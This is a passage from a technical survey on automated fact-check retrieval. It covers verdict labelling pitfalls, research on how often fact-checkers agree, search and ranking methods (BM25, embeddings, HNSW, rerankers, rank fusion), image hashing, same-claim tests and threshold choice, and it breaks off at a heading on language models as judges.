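A verdict makes sense only beside the sentence it judges. The claim field should contain the disputed claim, but sometimes it contains the correction. Rothermel and colleagues found that the claim text in ClaimReview is often malformed, and that it can give away the verdict. Collectors create the same problem when they use a headline as the claim. For the water rumour, there are four possible combinations:

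| Sentence in the claim field | Label | Result for someone who searches for the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Sipping water prevents infection | False | Right |
| Sipping water does not prevent infection | True | Right, but misleading if the reader notices only the label |
| Sipping water does not prevent infection | False | Wrong |
| Sipping water prevents infection | True | Wrong |

A headline such as PolitiFact's on drinking water would produce the third case. *FACTors* includes an article from the fact-checking site Science Feedback with a similar headline, which begins "No, HAARP can't create floods". HAARP is an American research station that studies the upper atmosphere, and the article's verdict is "Incorrect". The dataset has the right claim for this article, but the team took claims from page titles or descriptions where publishers had no usable tags.

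The second case is harder to spot because nothing in the record is wrong. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to pair articles from Snopes and PolitiFact. The software matched Snopes's "Five people died during the Jan. 6, 2021, U.S. Capitol riot", rated True, with a PolitiFact article on the claim that only one person died that day, rated False. The two ratings are consistent. But a user who entered the PolitiFact claim and received the Snopes article could see "True" and conclude that only one person had died.

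The most reliable fix is to go back to the article. *AVeriTeC*'s annotators read it and wrote down the claim as it was originally made, rather than as the fact-checker worded it. Rothermel and colleagues had language models rewrite each claim using the article. Other models then checked the rewrites and removed 480 claims that still revealed the verdict, lacked a necessary picture or video, or were too long.

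True verdicts are rare, so a "True" label is worth rechecking by hand, which takes little time. If an index takes in 250 articles a day and 4.3% are labelled True, a person has about 11 to read. Software can also flag any claim that contains "not" or "can't" and is labelled False. It should not reverse the label automatically, because many rumours are negative statements, such as "vaccines do not work".

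### How far fact-checkers agree

A common scale encourages users to treat a "False" from one publisher like a "False" from another. To test whether this is justified, the political scientist Chloe Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The sample contained 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the *Post* about statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Two raters found 77 statements that both organisations had checked, and the verdicts agreed on 49 (64%). The fact-checkers agreed fairly often on outright truths and falsehoods, but less often on statements in the middle of the scale.

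An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance is important because most verdicts are False. Two people who picked labels at random, in the proportions 76.3%, 19.4% and 4.3%, would agree 62% of the time.

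Lee and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. Their software found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4%), and 521 of these pairs (69.6%) had the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228:

- In 98 pairs, Snopes had used one of its more specific labels.
- In 59, the fact-checkers had concentrated on different aspects. Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose Mostly False over False because their office budgets had grown.
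- In 57, the claims were not really the same.
- In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had rated it False. One was a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine, which PolitiFact checked three days after Snopes.
- One pair was a real contradiction. Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship, and the two organisations disagreed about whether this meant immigrants or all Americans.

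Some of the 749 pairs were not real matches. *Matching claims appendix* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that a quarter of the software's matches were wrong in a test on Lim's data. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs were mismatches. The researchers found 57 among the disagreements, so the agreements may include another 130 or so, in which two different claims happened to get the same rating. Removing both groups would leave the agreement rate at about 70%, but this is a rough estimate. The finding that contradictions are rare is more reliable, because the team read every disagreement.

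Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, checked 513 statements by Donald Trump that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4% of them in the *Washington Post*'s database of false and misleading statements. When both outlets had graded a statement, their grades had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. For instance, Trump's remark about winning awards for environmental protection received four Pinocchios from the *Post* but Half True from PolitiFact.

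The researchers also report almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but the design made disagreement hard to find. If the *Post* had judged one of the 513 statements true, that statement would have been missing from its database and counted as unchecked. A better test started with 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and only one of them appeared in the *Post*'s database.

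Evidence from other settings is broadly similar. *FACTors* summarises a study of the 2022 Brazilian election in which 97 (68%) of 142 overlapping fact-checks from five organisations agreed. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) examined tweets that had replies linking to fact-checks. When a tweet had several such links, an average of 97.9% agreed with the majority verdict, although different replies could link to the same article.

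All these studies depend on which claims the fact-checkers chose. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this dependence by having three professionals research the same 207 news articles. Small, politically balanced groups of lay people, who read only the headline and opening, agreed with the professionals' average rating about as well as the professionals agreed with one another. That level would have been much harder to match if the professionals had agreed almost perfectly.

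### Low overlap with high agreement

Fact-checkers rarely examine the same claim, but when they do, they seldom contradict each other. Overlap is measured as a share of all the claims an organisation checks, while agreement is measured only on the claims that both check. If two organisations each check 1,000 claims, have 70 in common and agree on 69 of those, the overlap is 7% and the agreement is about 99%.

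Overlap depends mainly on what each newsroom sets out to cover. The *Post* tried to record every false statement Trump made as president, so its database contained most of those PolitiFact had checked. Snopes covers internet rumours of all kinds, and had checked only eight of 100 Trump statements sampled at random from PolitiFact.

Claims checked by two organisations are probably more prominent than the rest and may be more clearly false, so high agreement on them does not show that two organisations would agree about an obscure or ambiguous claim. In *FACTors*, about 97% of the distinct claims have a verdict from only one organisation. Low overlap helps an index cover more claims, but it means that most of the verdicts cannot be compared with another organisation's.

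### Showing the original wording

A common label is useful for sorting and filtering, but the result should also show the publisher's own verdict and the claim it refers to. A reader who sees "HAARP can't create floods" beside "Incorrect" may notice that something is wrong. The original wording also explains many apparent conflicts. "Unproven" on 9 April and "False" on 12 April suggest that the evidence changed, while "Other" and "False" suggest that the fact-checkers disagree.

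A verdict's original wording also shows whose judgement it is. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that runs the IFCN, described choosing a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method", and noted that editors' standards may change over time. Converting the verdict to a common label adds a second judgement, made by people or software that did not investigate the claim.

Sentence verdicts take up more space and may need translation, and one fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* warned that their verbs can be less than neutral. For these reasons, an index should store the common label and the method that produced it alongside the unchanged original text. If the scheme turns out to be wrong, the index's operators can then convert the verdicts again without returning to every publisher's site.

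## Searching the index for candidates

Most systems search the index by comparing words, embeddings or both. A person or a slower program can later remove wrong candidates, but neither can recover a fact-check that the search missed.

### Matching words with BM25

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores each fact-check by the words it shares with the query. The search engine keeps a list of the fact-checks that contain each word, so it can skip all those that share none. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, give the version used in Lucene, an open-source library behind many search applications:

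score = sum, over the shared words, of idf × tf ÷ (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × L ÷ Lavg))

idf = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

N is the number of fact-checks in the index, and n is the number that contain the word. The idf is higher for rarer words. In the fact-check being scored, tf is the number of times the word appears and L is the length in words. Lavg is the average length of the fact-checks in the index. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. Long texts score lower because they are more likely to contain the word by chance.

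The setting k1 controls the effect of repetition, and b controls the effect of length. The defaults in Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity* are k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75. With these defaults, a word that appears once in a text of average length adds 45% of its idf to the score, and a word that appears ten times adds 89%.

The table shows scores for the five fact-checks about water and breathing tests, using simplified claim texts that average nine words. The first query is the tip from the audio message, "Take a sip of warm water every 20 minutes". The second query, "Frequent small drinks wash the virus out of your throat", gives much the same advice in other words.

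| Fact-check | Claim text in the index | Words | Audio tip | Reworded tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Sipping water every 15 minutes prevents coronavirus infection | 8 | 0.97 | 0 |
| BOOM | Japanese doctors say drinking water every 15 minutes prevents coronavirus infection | 11 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Full Fact, cure | Drinking and gargling water cures coronavirus | 6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Full Fact, breathing test | Holding your breath tests for coronavirus, and drinking water prevents it | 11 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
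| AFP | Holding your breath for ten seconds tests for coronavirus | 9 | 0 | 0.40 |

The audio tip shares "water", "every" and "minutes" with the PolitiFact claim. Four of the five texts contain "water", so its idf is ln(1 + 1.5 ÷ 4.5) = 0.288. "Every" and "minutes" appear only in the same two texts, so each has an idf of ln(1 + 3.5 ÷ 2.5) = 0.875. For a text of eight words, the part of the formula with k1 and b is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 8 ÷ 9) = 1.1, so each word contributes 1 ÷ 2.1 = 0.476 of its idf. The total is (0.288 + 0.875 + 0.875) × 0.476 = 0.97.

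The reworded tip shares no words with the PolitiFact claim, so that claim scores zero. The AFP article comes first because it contains "your", although it has nothing to do with drinking. Search engines can ignore such common words and reduce "drinks" and "drinking" to the same stem. That would bring up the three claims that mention drinking, but the PolitiFact claim uses "sipping" and would still score zero.

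The original BM25 formula omits the "1 +" in the idf, so any word found in more than half of the texts gets a negative weight. In this tiny index, mentioning water would lower an article's score. The difference rarely matters in a large collection. Kamphuis and colleagues compared eight versions of BM25 on three collections of news articles and found no significant difference in result quality.

BM25 works best when a claim contains a rare name or number, which people tend to repeat exactly. It also needs no training. But a Hindi post and an English fact-check may have no words in common, so one has to be translated first.

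### Comparing embeddings

An embedding search can match texts that share no words. A language model produces a list of numbers for each token in a text, and these lists are combined into one, the text's embedding, for example by averaging them. In *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Lenc, Cífka and colleagues (2025) combined each post with any text found in its image, and each fact-check's title with its claim, then computed one embedding for each combined text. A system can compute the fact-checks' embeddings in advance, so it needs only one new embedding per query.

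The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings often have around a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the query is (3, 4) and a fact-check is (4, 3), both have length 5, and their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. For a fact-check at (5, 0), the similarity is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. A fact-check at (6, 8), twice the query, gets the maximum of 1 because it points in the same direction and length doesn't affect the score.

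The embedding reflects a claim's topic as well as its meaning, so "water prevents infection" and "water cures infection" are likely to have close embeddings even though they need different evidence. Posts with several claims can also be hard to match, because one embedding for all ten tips in the audio message may not be close to a fact-check of any of them.

### Searching without comparing everything

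The simplest embedding search compares the query with every fact-check. With the 272,447 claims in the 2025 competition and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, each query takes about 280 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do in well under a second. This may be enough for a fact-checking organisation, but a platform that checks millions of posts a day has more reason to use a faster method.

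Approximate nearest-neighbour search is faster but can miss some of the closest entries. A common method is HNSW, which Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, built from layers of linked entries. Every fact-check is in the bottom layer, and a random draw decides how many of the higher layers it also joins, so each layer has far fewer entries than the one below. A search works as follows:

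1. Start at a fixed entry in the top layer, where links cover long distances.
2. Compare the query with the entries linked to this one and move to the closest. Repeat until no linked entry is closer.
3. Go down one layer, where the links are shorter, and continue from the same entry.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the best candidates so far, perhaps 100, and follow their links until nothing closer turns up.

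The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the index's size, so an index ten times larger needs only a few more steps. Using a longer list in the last step finds more of the true nearest entries but takes more time. New fact-checks can be added one at a time, which suits an index that grows every day.

Fact-checks about the same rumour form tight groups. If each fact-check linked only to its closest neighbours, a search that began elsewhere might never reach the group. Malkov and Yashunin's method, HNSW, therefore uses links that lead in different directions. *HENN* (2025) still lists HNSW among the most widely used methods of its kind.

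### Training with right and wrong examples

General embedding models learn from many kinds of text, and their measure of similarity may not suit fact-checking. Contrastive training adjusts a model using posts paired with fact-checks known to match them. It moves each post's embedding closer to that of its matching fact-check and further from those of other fact-checks.

The simplest source of wrong examples is the batch, the group of pairs that the model processes together. For each post, the fact-checks that belong to the other posts in the batch serve as wrong answers. Chivereanu and Tufis (2025), in *RACAI at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, used this loss, which training tries to reduce:

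loss = −ln(exp(s ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(sⱼ ÷ τ) over all fact-checks in the batch)

Here s is the post's similarity to the right fact-check, and sⱼ is its similarity to each fact-check j, including the right one. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. Training averages the loss over all posts in the batch.

Suppose the post is the water tip, τ is 0.1, and the PolitiFact article has a similarity of 0.8. The batch also contains two other fact-checks, one about HAARP and floods (0.2) and another about deaths at the Capitol riot (0.1). The loss is 0.003, so training on this example barely changes the model. If the article about water as a cure (0.6) replaces the one about the Capitol riot, the loss rises to 0.129, nearly forty times as much. To reduce it, the model has to learn the difference between preventing an infection and curing it.

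The cure article is a hard negative, a fact-check that looks like a match but isn't. To find hard negatives, developers usually search with an existing model and take high-ranking fact-checks not marked as matches. Devadiga, Suneesh and colleagues (2025), in *TIFIN India at SemEval-2025*, found that training on matching pairs alone barely helped, while adding hard negatives brought large gains. They tried 5 to 80 hard negatives per post. The benefit levelled off at about 40, but they settled on 20 to save computing time.

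But some hard negatives are correct matches that nobody has recorded. If the training data link the water tip only to PolitiFact, a search for hard negatives will pick the BOOM article, and the model will learn to rank a correct match lower. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack many valid links. They added 3,351 by giving any two posts that shared a fact-check each other's remaining fact-checks.

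Large batches reduce the need for hard negatives, probably because they contain more difficult examples by chance. Abootorabi, Ghahramani Kure and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, reported no significant gain from adding hard negatives to large batches. Teams that use hard negatives should first have a person read a sample and count how many are real matches.

### Reranking with a slower model

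An embedding search encodes the query and the fact-check separately. A reranker processes them together, so it can compare details such as who said something or whether water is supposed to prevent or cure a disease. This takes much longer. If one comparison took a tenth of a second, comparing the query with all 272,447 claims would take more than seven hours, while comparing it with the best 50 would take five seconds. Systems therefore use a fast search to find candidates and a reranker to sort them.

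A reranker can only sort the candidates that the search returns. Abootorabi and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 15 candidates for each post and asked it to rank the best ten, so it could not pick a correct fact-check that the search had placed sixteenth or lower.

Reranking can also make results worse. Devadiga and colleagues tested four conventional rerankers with each of two embedding models, and success@10 fell in all eight cases, possibly because the rerankers suited web searches better than social media posts. A large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, improved the results slightly, but the team concluded that the gain did not justify the resources it required. That conclusion depends partly on the measure, because moving the right article from eighth place to first helps readers but leaves success@10 unchanged.

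### Merging ranked lists

A system that runs several searches has to combine their results. Adding the scores makes little sense, because a BM25 score has no fixed maximum and a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed as a simple baseline, uses only the positions:

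fused score = sum, over the lists, of 1 ÷ (60 + position)

The next table merges the embedding ranking from the earlier example with an invented ranking from a reranker.

| Fact-check | Embedding position | Reranker position | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 1 | 1 | 1/61 + 1/61 = 0.0328 |
| BOOM | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| Full Fact, cure | 2 | 4 | 1/62 + 1/64 = 0.0318 |
| Full Fact, breathing test | 4 | 3 | 1/64 + 1/63 = 0.0315 |
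| AFP | 5 | 5 | 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.0308 |

BOOM's article moves above the cure article, which is an improvement. But the cure article still ranks above Full Fact's article on the breathing test, which does cover the water claim, so the merged list is worse than the reranker's own. Fusion helps when the lists contain different errors, but it can also produce a worse ranking than the better list.

The constant 60 limits the influence of a single list. Without it, first place would count twice as much as second, and one bad search could push a wrong article to the top. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 after early tests, in which values from 30 to 100 worked almost equally well.

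Merging BM25 with embeddings is common, but in tests by Devadiga and colleagues it helped only weaker embedding models. It seemed to make the best ones worse, perhaps because they already captured most of what the shared words could add. Lenc and colleagues used a simpler method to merge results from two embedding models. They took the top five from each, removed duplicates and filled the empty places from further down the lists. This helped for some languages, but not when the post and the fact-check could be in different languages.

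### Translate everything, or use a multilingual model

To match a Hindi post to an English fact-check, a system can translate both texts into English and use an English embedding model. It can also skip translation and use a multilingual model, which should place texts with the same meaning close together whatever their language.

Translating texts into English used to have a clear advantage over using the originals. Pikuliak and colleagues got better results with translations in their 2023 study. In *Finding Already Debunked Narratives via Multistage Retrieval*, Singh, Scarton and colleagues (2023) found that multilingual models without special training could not beat BM25. By 2025, however, Peng and colleagues saw only negligible differences between the best translation-based and multilingual systems.

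Comparisons between whole systems can mislead because the models also differ in size. Lenc and colleagues chose translation after multilingual models did worse in their tests. But the multilingual model they report had about 350 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while their best English-centred model had about 7 billion.

Abootorabi and colleagues compared original texts with English translations more fairly by giving both to the same multilingual model, BGE-M3. The originals worked slightly better when the post and fact-check were in the same language. When the languages differed, the translations worked better, with a success@10 of about 50% against 41% for the originals. The team had not yet trained the model for this task, and training can raise crosslingual scores considerably.

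A translation error affects every later step. If the translator renders a slang word for a vaccine literally, the search will be for the wrong subject. Translation also takes a little time. Devadiga and colleagues translated the competition's test posts in 61 minutes on one consumer graphics card, a little under half a second per post. A multilingual model needs no translation but may handle some languages poorly if its training data included little text in them.

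Combining original texts with translations does not always help either. According to Peng and colleagues, it improved one team's results when the languages matched but often hurt crosslingual searches. The choice is best made separately for each language, by testing with real queries. The competition's results are a limited guide because most of its crosslingual pairs include English. A system that finds English fact-checks for Hindi posts could still fail to find Turkish ones.

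### Two systems from 2025

The systems from TIFIN India, a technology company, and RACAI, an institute of the Romanian Academy, used these two approaches and ranked close together near the top of the competition.

TIFIN India's system, described by Devadiga and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Aya Expanse, a language model with 8 billion parameters, translates the post into English.
2. Stella, an English embedding model with about 400 million parameters, finds the 50 closest claims. The team had trained it on translated posts with 20 hard negatives each.
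3. Qwen2.5-72B reorders the 50 candidates.
4. Reciprocal rank fusion merges the new order with Stella's original ranking.

Most of the gain came from translation and training Stella. The last two steps together added less than two percentage points to success@10. The first two steps also run on a single consumer graphics card, whereas the team had to use a cloud service for Qwen. A small organisation could leave out the reranker and keep nearly all of the benefit.

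RACAI's system has only one search step. Chivereanu and Tufis used a much larger multilingual model, BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, with 9 billion parameters. They kept posts and claims in their original languages and placed a short instruction describing the task before each post. They trained the model in very large batches, using the other fact-checks in each batch as wrong answers, and did not search for hard negatives.

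Changing all 9 billion parameters would have taken a lot of computation, so they used LoRA, which leaves the model as it is and trains a small set of additional parameters, in this case about 54 million, or 0.6% of the model's size. They also tried prompt tuning, which replaces the written instruction with numbers that are adjusted in training. It trained only 75,264 parameters and still clearly beat the written instruction, especially across languages, although LoRA did better.

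Each of the model's embeddings has 3,584 numbers, so at two bytes per number, 272,447 claims would take up about 2 GB. The team therefore tested Matryoshka training, which adds the loss for the whole embedding to the losses for shorter versions made of its first 128, 256, 512 numbers and so on. This moves the most useful information to the front, so the system can drop the later numbers. With only 64 numbers per claim, the same index would need about 35 MB, and ranking quality fell by only 2%.

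Chivereanu and Tufis also examined their system's failures. Some posts were long and contained several claims, and the system searched for the wrong one. In other cases, it confused similar events from different years, so the researchers suggest using the post's date to narrow the search. This would help with floods or elections, but a strict date filter would remove the old fact-checks that the system is meant to find.

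### Claim2Vec and groups of matching claims

Both systems were trained on posts paired with fact-checks. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) instead trained an embedding model on fact-checked claims that match one another. If an index already groups matching claims, a search that finds one can return the whole group, with verdicts from several publishers and in several languages.

The training data came from a collection of 85,300 claims in 78 languages. Its creators had searched for close neighbours, used three language models to check whether each of 185,000 pairs matched, and joined the matching pairs into about 30,900 groups. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga divided the groups by topic. They trained on 28,000 matching pairs mainly about world politics and tested on groups mainly about COVID-19, so a model that had only memorised political rumours would have done badly.

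The researchers started from BGE-M3, which had separated some claims that belonged together. It split one group into three because the wording varied between "heart attack" and "heart poison" and one claim was in Serbo-Croatian. They trained the model further on batches of 32 pairs, using the other claims in each batch as negatives, or examples of non-matches. They left out hard negatives, even though the pairs rejected by the language models would have supplied plenty. Because most groups contain only two claims, the negatives in a batch were unlikely to include a real match.

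Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a smaller distance means a closer match. After Claim2Vec was trained, the average distance between matching claims fell from 0.22 to 0.20, while the average between similar-looking claims that did not match rose from 0.42 to 0.52. Most of the improvement came from moving non-matching claims further apart, although the model had never trained on those pairs. Claim2Vec also grouped claims better than 14 other embedding models, and groups containing claims in several languages improved the most.

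These results are for sorting fact-checks into groups. Claim2Vec still needs testing with posts as queries, because posts are long, informal and full of other material, while the claims in an index are usually short and tidy.

The grouping method can also put claims together that don't match each other. If claim A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group. Full Fact's article about the breathing test also covers drinking water, so it matches both PolitiFact's article on water and AFP's on holding one's breath. The rule would group all three, and someone who asked about water could receive AFP's verdict on holding one's breath. The collection assumes that each claim states a single fact, so an index that uses such groups should first split claims that state more than one.

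### Text in pictures and words in recordings

Many posts make their claim in a picture or recording. Singh and colleagues had native speakers examine 1,600 tweets linked to fact-checks, and 853 of the tweets (53%) contained misinformation in an image or video. The text of many of these tweets also made the false claim, so a text search could still find a match.

Text recognition software can read the words in an image and add them to the post's text. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a Spanish post complains only that the left always lies and cheats. The attached screenshot contains the claim that a polling station put the ballot papers of the parties Vox and Volt side by side to confuse elderly voters. A search without the words from the screenshot would have almost nothing to match to a fact-check.

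Text-recognition software can misread stylised or blurred text, and it picks up usernames, dates and buttons from screenshots. Abootorabi and colleagues used GPT-4o to combine the post and the recognised text into one clean version, which improved the search. However, they required each version to have at least ten words, and a model that has to lengthen a three-word post may add something the author never said. A system should use such rewrites only for searching and keep the original for the person who judges the match.

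Speech recognition turns voice messages and the speech in videos into text, which then goes through the same search as any other text. Transcription errors in names and numbers harm matching the most, because those words often identify the claim. Background noise, dialects and switches between languages make errors more likely. To find exact copies of a recording, a system can also compare audio fingerprints, short codes based on the strongest frequencies at each moment. A fingerprint can identify a forwarded voice message even if the transcript is poor, but it can't match a recording of another person reading the same text.

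### Recognising copies of an image

Ordinary software can tell whether two image files are identical, but saving a picture again at lower quality changes the file. A perceptual hash is a short code based on how the picture looks. One simple version works like this:

1. Shrink the image to a grid nine squares wide and eight high, and remove the colour.
2. Compare the brightness of each square with that of the square to its right.
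3. Write 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it is not, which gives 64 digits.
4. Count the digits that differ between two images. Few differences suggest a copy.

If four neighbouring squares have brightness values of 120, 130, 125 and 90, the digits are 0, 1 and 1. Compression might change the values to 118, 131, 124 and 92, but the digits stay the same. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of the 64 digits on average, so a system might treat a picture with up to ten differences as a likely copy.

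A slight crop usually changes only some of the digits in an image's hash, but a heavy crop, a mirror image or a large added caption can change so many that the match fails. Systems can reduce this problem by storing hashes of several parts of each image. For video, they can take a frame every second or so and look for a series of matching frames, which also finds a short clip cut from a longer recording.

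Image embeddings tolerate larger changes. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the system compares these lists by cosine similarity, as it does for text. Some models, such as CLIP, are trained on pictures with their captions, so a written query can also find an image. But two photographs of different floods may have very similar embeddings, so it makes sense to use embeddings to find candidates and then compare hashes or smaller details to check whether they show the same photograph.

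### A genuine photograph with a false caption

Even a perfect image match may lead to the wrong verdict. Singh and colleagues' collection of fact-checks includes one about a photograph of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, sitting on the floor. Posts claimed it showed him joining a protest in support of Indian farmers, but it came from a Diwali celebration in 2015. The photograph is genuine and only the caption is false. The table shows how this fact-check applies to four posts, the last three of which are invented.

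| Photograph | Caption | Does the "false" verdict apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The Diwali photograph | Trudeau joins the farmers' protest | Yes |
| The Diwali photograph | Trudeau celebrates Diwali in 2015 | No, the caption is true |
| The Diwali photograph | Trudeau attends a wedding in 2023 | No, but the article shows that this caption is also false |
| Another photograph | Trudeau joins the farmers' protest | Yes, if Trudeau did not join it, but the article may show only where the first photograph came from |

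A system that compares only images treats the first three posts alike and could label an accurate caption as false. One that compares only text misses the third post and returns the fact-check for the fourth without detecting that the evidence is different. The system should therefore search for the image and the caption separately, merge the results, and record which of the two matched.

The index should also store what the fact-checker found about the photograph, such as its date, place and original source. A reader who sees the entry "Diwali celebration, 2015" can tell that the wedding caption is wrong, even though no one has checked that claim.

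## Deciding whether a candidate checks the same claim

A search ranks whatever the index contains, so some article always comes first. If someone searches the small index of articles about water and breathing tests for the claim that phone masts spread the coronavirus, they will get the same five articles in some order, although none mentions phone masts. They will probably see the verdict "False", because about three quarters of the verdicts counted in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* are False. That verdict is correct for the phone mast claim, but a true claim could just as easily get it.

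After the search, a person or program has to decide whether any candidate checks the claim the user asked about, and must be able to conclude that none does.

### A practical test for the same claim

A candidate checks the same claim if its verdict and evidence would also settle the new claim. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) similarly looks for messages whose claims "can be served with one fact-check". The table applies the test to some pairs, most of them invented.

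| What differs | Claim in the index | New claim | Does the old fact-check settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Sipping water every 15 minutes prevents infection | Sipping water every 20 minutes prevents infection | Yes, the evidence covers any interval |
| Number | Members of Congress got a 21% pay rise | Members of Congress got a 3% pay rise | Only if the article gives the real change in pay |
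| Date | Unemployment is at a 50-year low (2019) | The same sentence, posted in 2026 | No, it needs new figures |
| Place | The tap water in one town contains too much lead | The tap water in the next town contains too much lead | No |
| Speaker | Japanese doctors recommend sipping water | The World Health Organization recommends sipping water | It settles whether the advice works, but not who gave it |
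| Negation | Sipping water prevents infection | Sipping water does not prevent infection | Yes, but the verdict has to be reversed |

A different number matters in one pair and not in the other, so no rule about wording can replace the test. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) explains that to check how many people bought a product, a professional fact-checker would confirm the year, examine how shops and online retailers count purchases, and break the figure down by country. An old verdict on a sales figure is safe to reuse only if the year, counting method and country are the same in the new claim.

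A matching system needs a third output, "opposite claim", for new claims that negate a fact-checked one. With only "match" and "no match" available, it will either attach "False" to an accurate correction or hide an article that would have confirmed it. When the system finds an opposite claim, it should show the article without its label instead of reversing the verdict, because the opposite of a false claim is usually true but the opposite of an unproven claim is also unproven.

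Claims can also differ in scope. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing scientific papers, has a useful rule: a result under narrow conditions does not match a broader claim if the missing conditions could change whether the claim is true. The system also splits compound statements before matching them. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, its precision was 96.4% and its recall was 94.1%, though scientific papers state their conditions more carefully than Facebook posts do.

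A fact-check of one claim can settle a second claim even when a fact-check of the second would not settle the first. An article showing that crime did not rise in Texas refutes the claim that crime rose in every American state, but an article that rates the claim about every state false leaves open whether crime rose in Texas.

Some studies use a much looser test. Yang and colleagues entered 1,000 false claims about COVID-19 into Google's fact-check search and judged 94% of the 290 results relevant, counting any result that addressed the same topic as the claim. By that standard, an article about water as a cure is relevant to a claim about water as prevention. Published figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing which test the researchers used.

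### High scores for the wrong fact-check

The similarity score from an embedding search is a poor guide to whether two claims are the same. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues tested two embedding models on 1,239 pairs of posts and fact-checks. With the better model, Multilingual E5, the first result was correct for only 38.8% of posts. Yet the first results all scored between about 0.8 and 1, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject almost none of them.

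The 38.8% is probably a little too low, because a different organisation's article on the same rumour could count as an error.

The most common top result was a fragment of JavaScript code, which a crawler had evidently stored in place of a claim. It ranked first for 12 posts, with an average similarity of 0.81, and appeared in the first 20 results for 159 posts. A bare link to a Google Drive file ranked first for five posts.

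The researchers call this retrieval bias, meaning that a search returns some entries more often than others regardless of relevance. They also found that the results leaned towards prominent subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The evidence for that is weaker, because an article that comes first for five posts may have five posts about it in the test set. The JavaScript fragment is a clearer case of bias, since it can't be the right match for any post.

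Builders can remove such entries by deleting claims that contain code or consist only of a link. They can also count how often each entry appears in the results and read the most frequent ones. This takes a few minutes and would have caught the fragment.

### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries, and the index holds a fact-check for 100 of them. The system finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly matches 45, or 5%, of the other 900. A third of its 135 matches are therefore wrong, even though it found most of the available fact-checks and wrongly matched few of the other queries.

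The reason is that queries without a fact-check are nine times as common as queries with one, so even a low error rate produces many errors. The share of wrong matches is:

wrong share = f × (1 − p) ÷ (f × (1 − p) + r × p)

Here p is the share of queries that have a fact-check in the index (the base rate), r is the share of those that the system finds, and f is the share of the remaining queries that it wrongly matches. The same system would be wrong in 5% of its matches if half of all queries had a fact-check, and in 73% if 2% had one.

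A low base rate is realistic. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Google's tool returned nothing for 842 of the 1,000 claims. The base rate also changes with the user. A fact-checker who looks up a famous rumour is more likely to find it in the index than someone asking about a message from a neighbour, so the same software will seem more reliable to the fact-checker.

Raising the threshold removes some correct matches along with wrong ones. The middle row below shows the system just described, and the other two show the same system at hypothetical settings.

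| Threshold | Right matches found | Right matches missed | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 180 | 65% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 9 | 11% |

The best threshold for accepting a match depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong match does four times as much harm as a missed one, the system should accept a candidate only when the probability that it is right exceeds 80%. At exactly 80%, the expected harm is the same either way, because accepting carries a 20% chance of the larger harm and rejecting carries an 80% chance of the smaller one. The ratio might be far higher than four for a platform that labels posts, and below one for a fact-checker.

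That calculation needs probabilities, but most scores are not probabilities. Word similarity is often low even for correct pairs. Shaar and colleagues found that only 27% of their correct PolitiFact pairs scored above 0.25 on a measure of shared words, compared with 50% of the pairs from Snopes. Each method, and preferably each language, needs its own threshold, chosen using real queries, including many that have no match.

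A system can also use two thresholds. It shows candidates above the upper one as matches, drops those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

### Language models as judges

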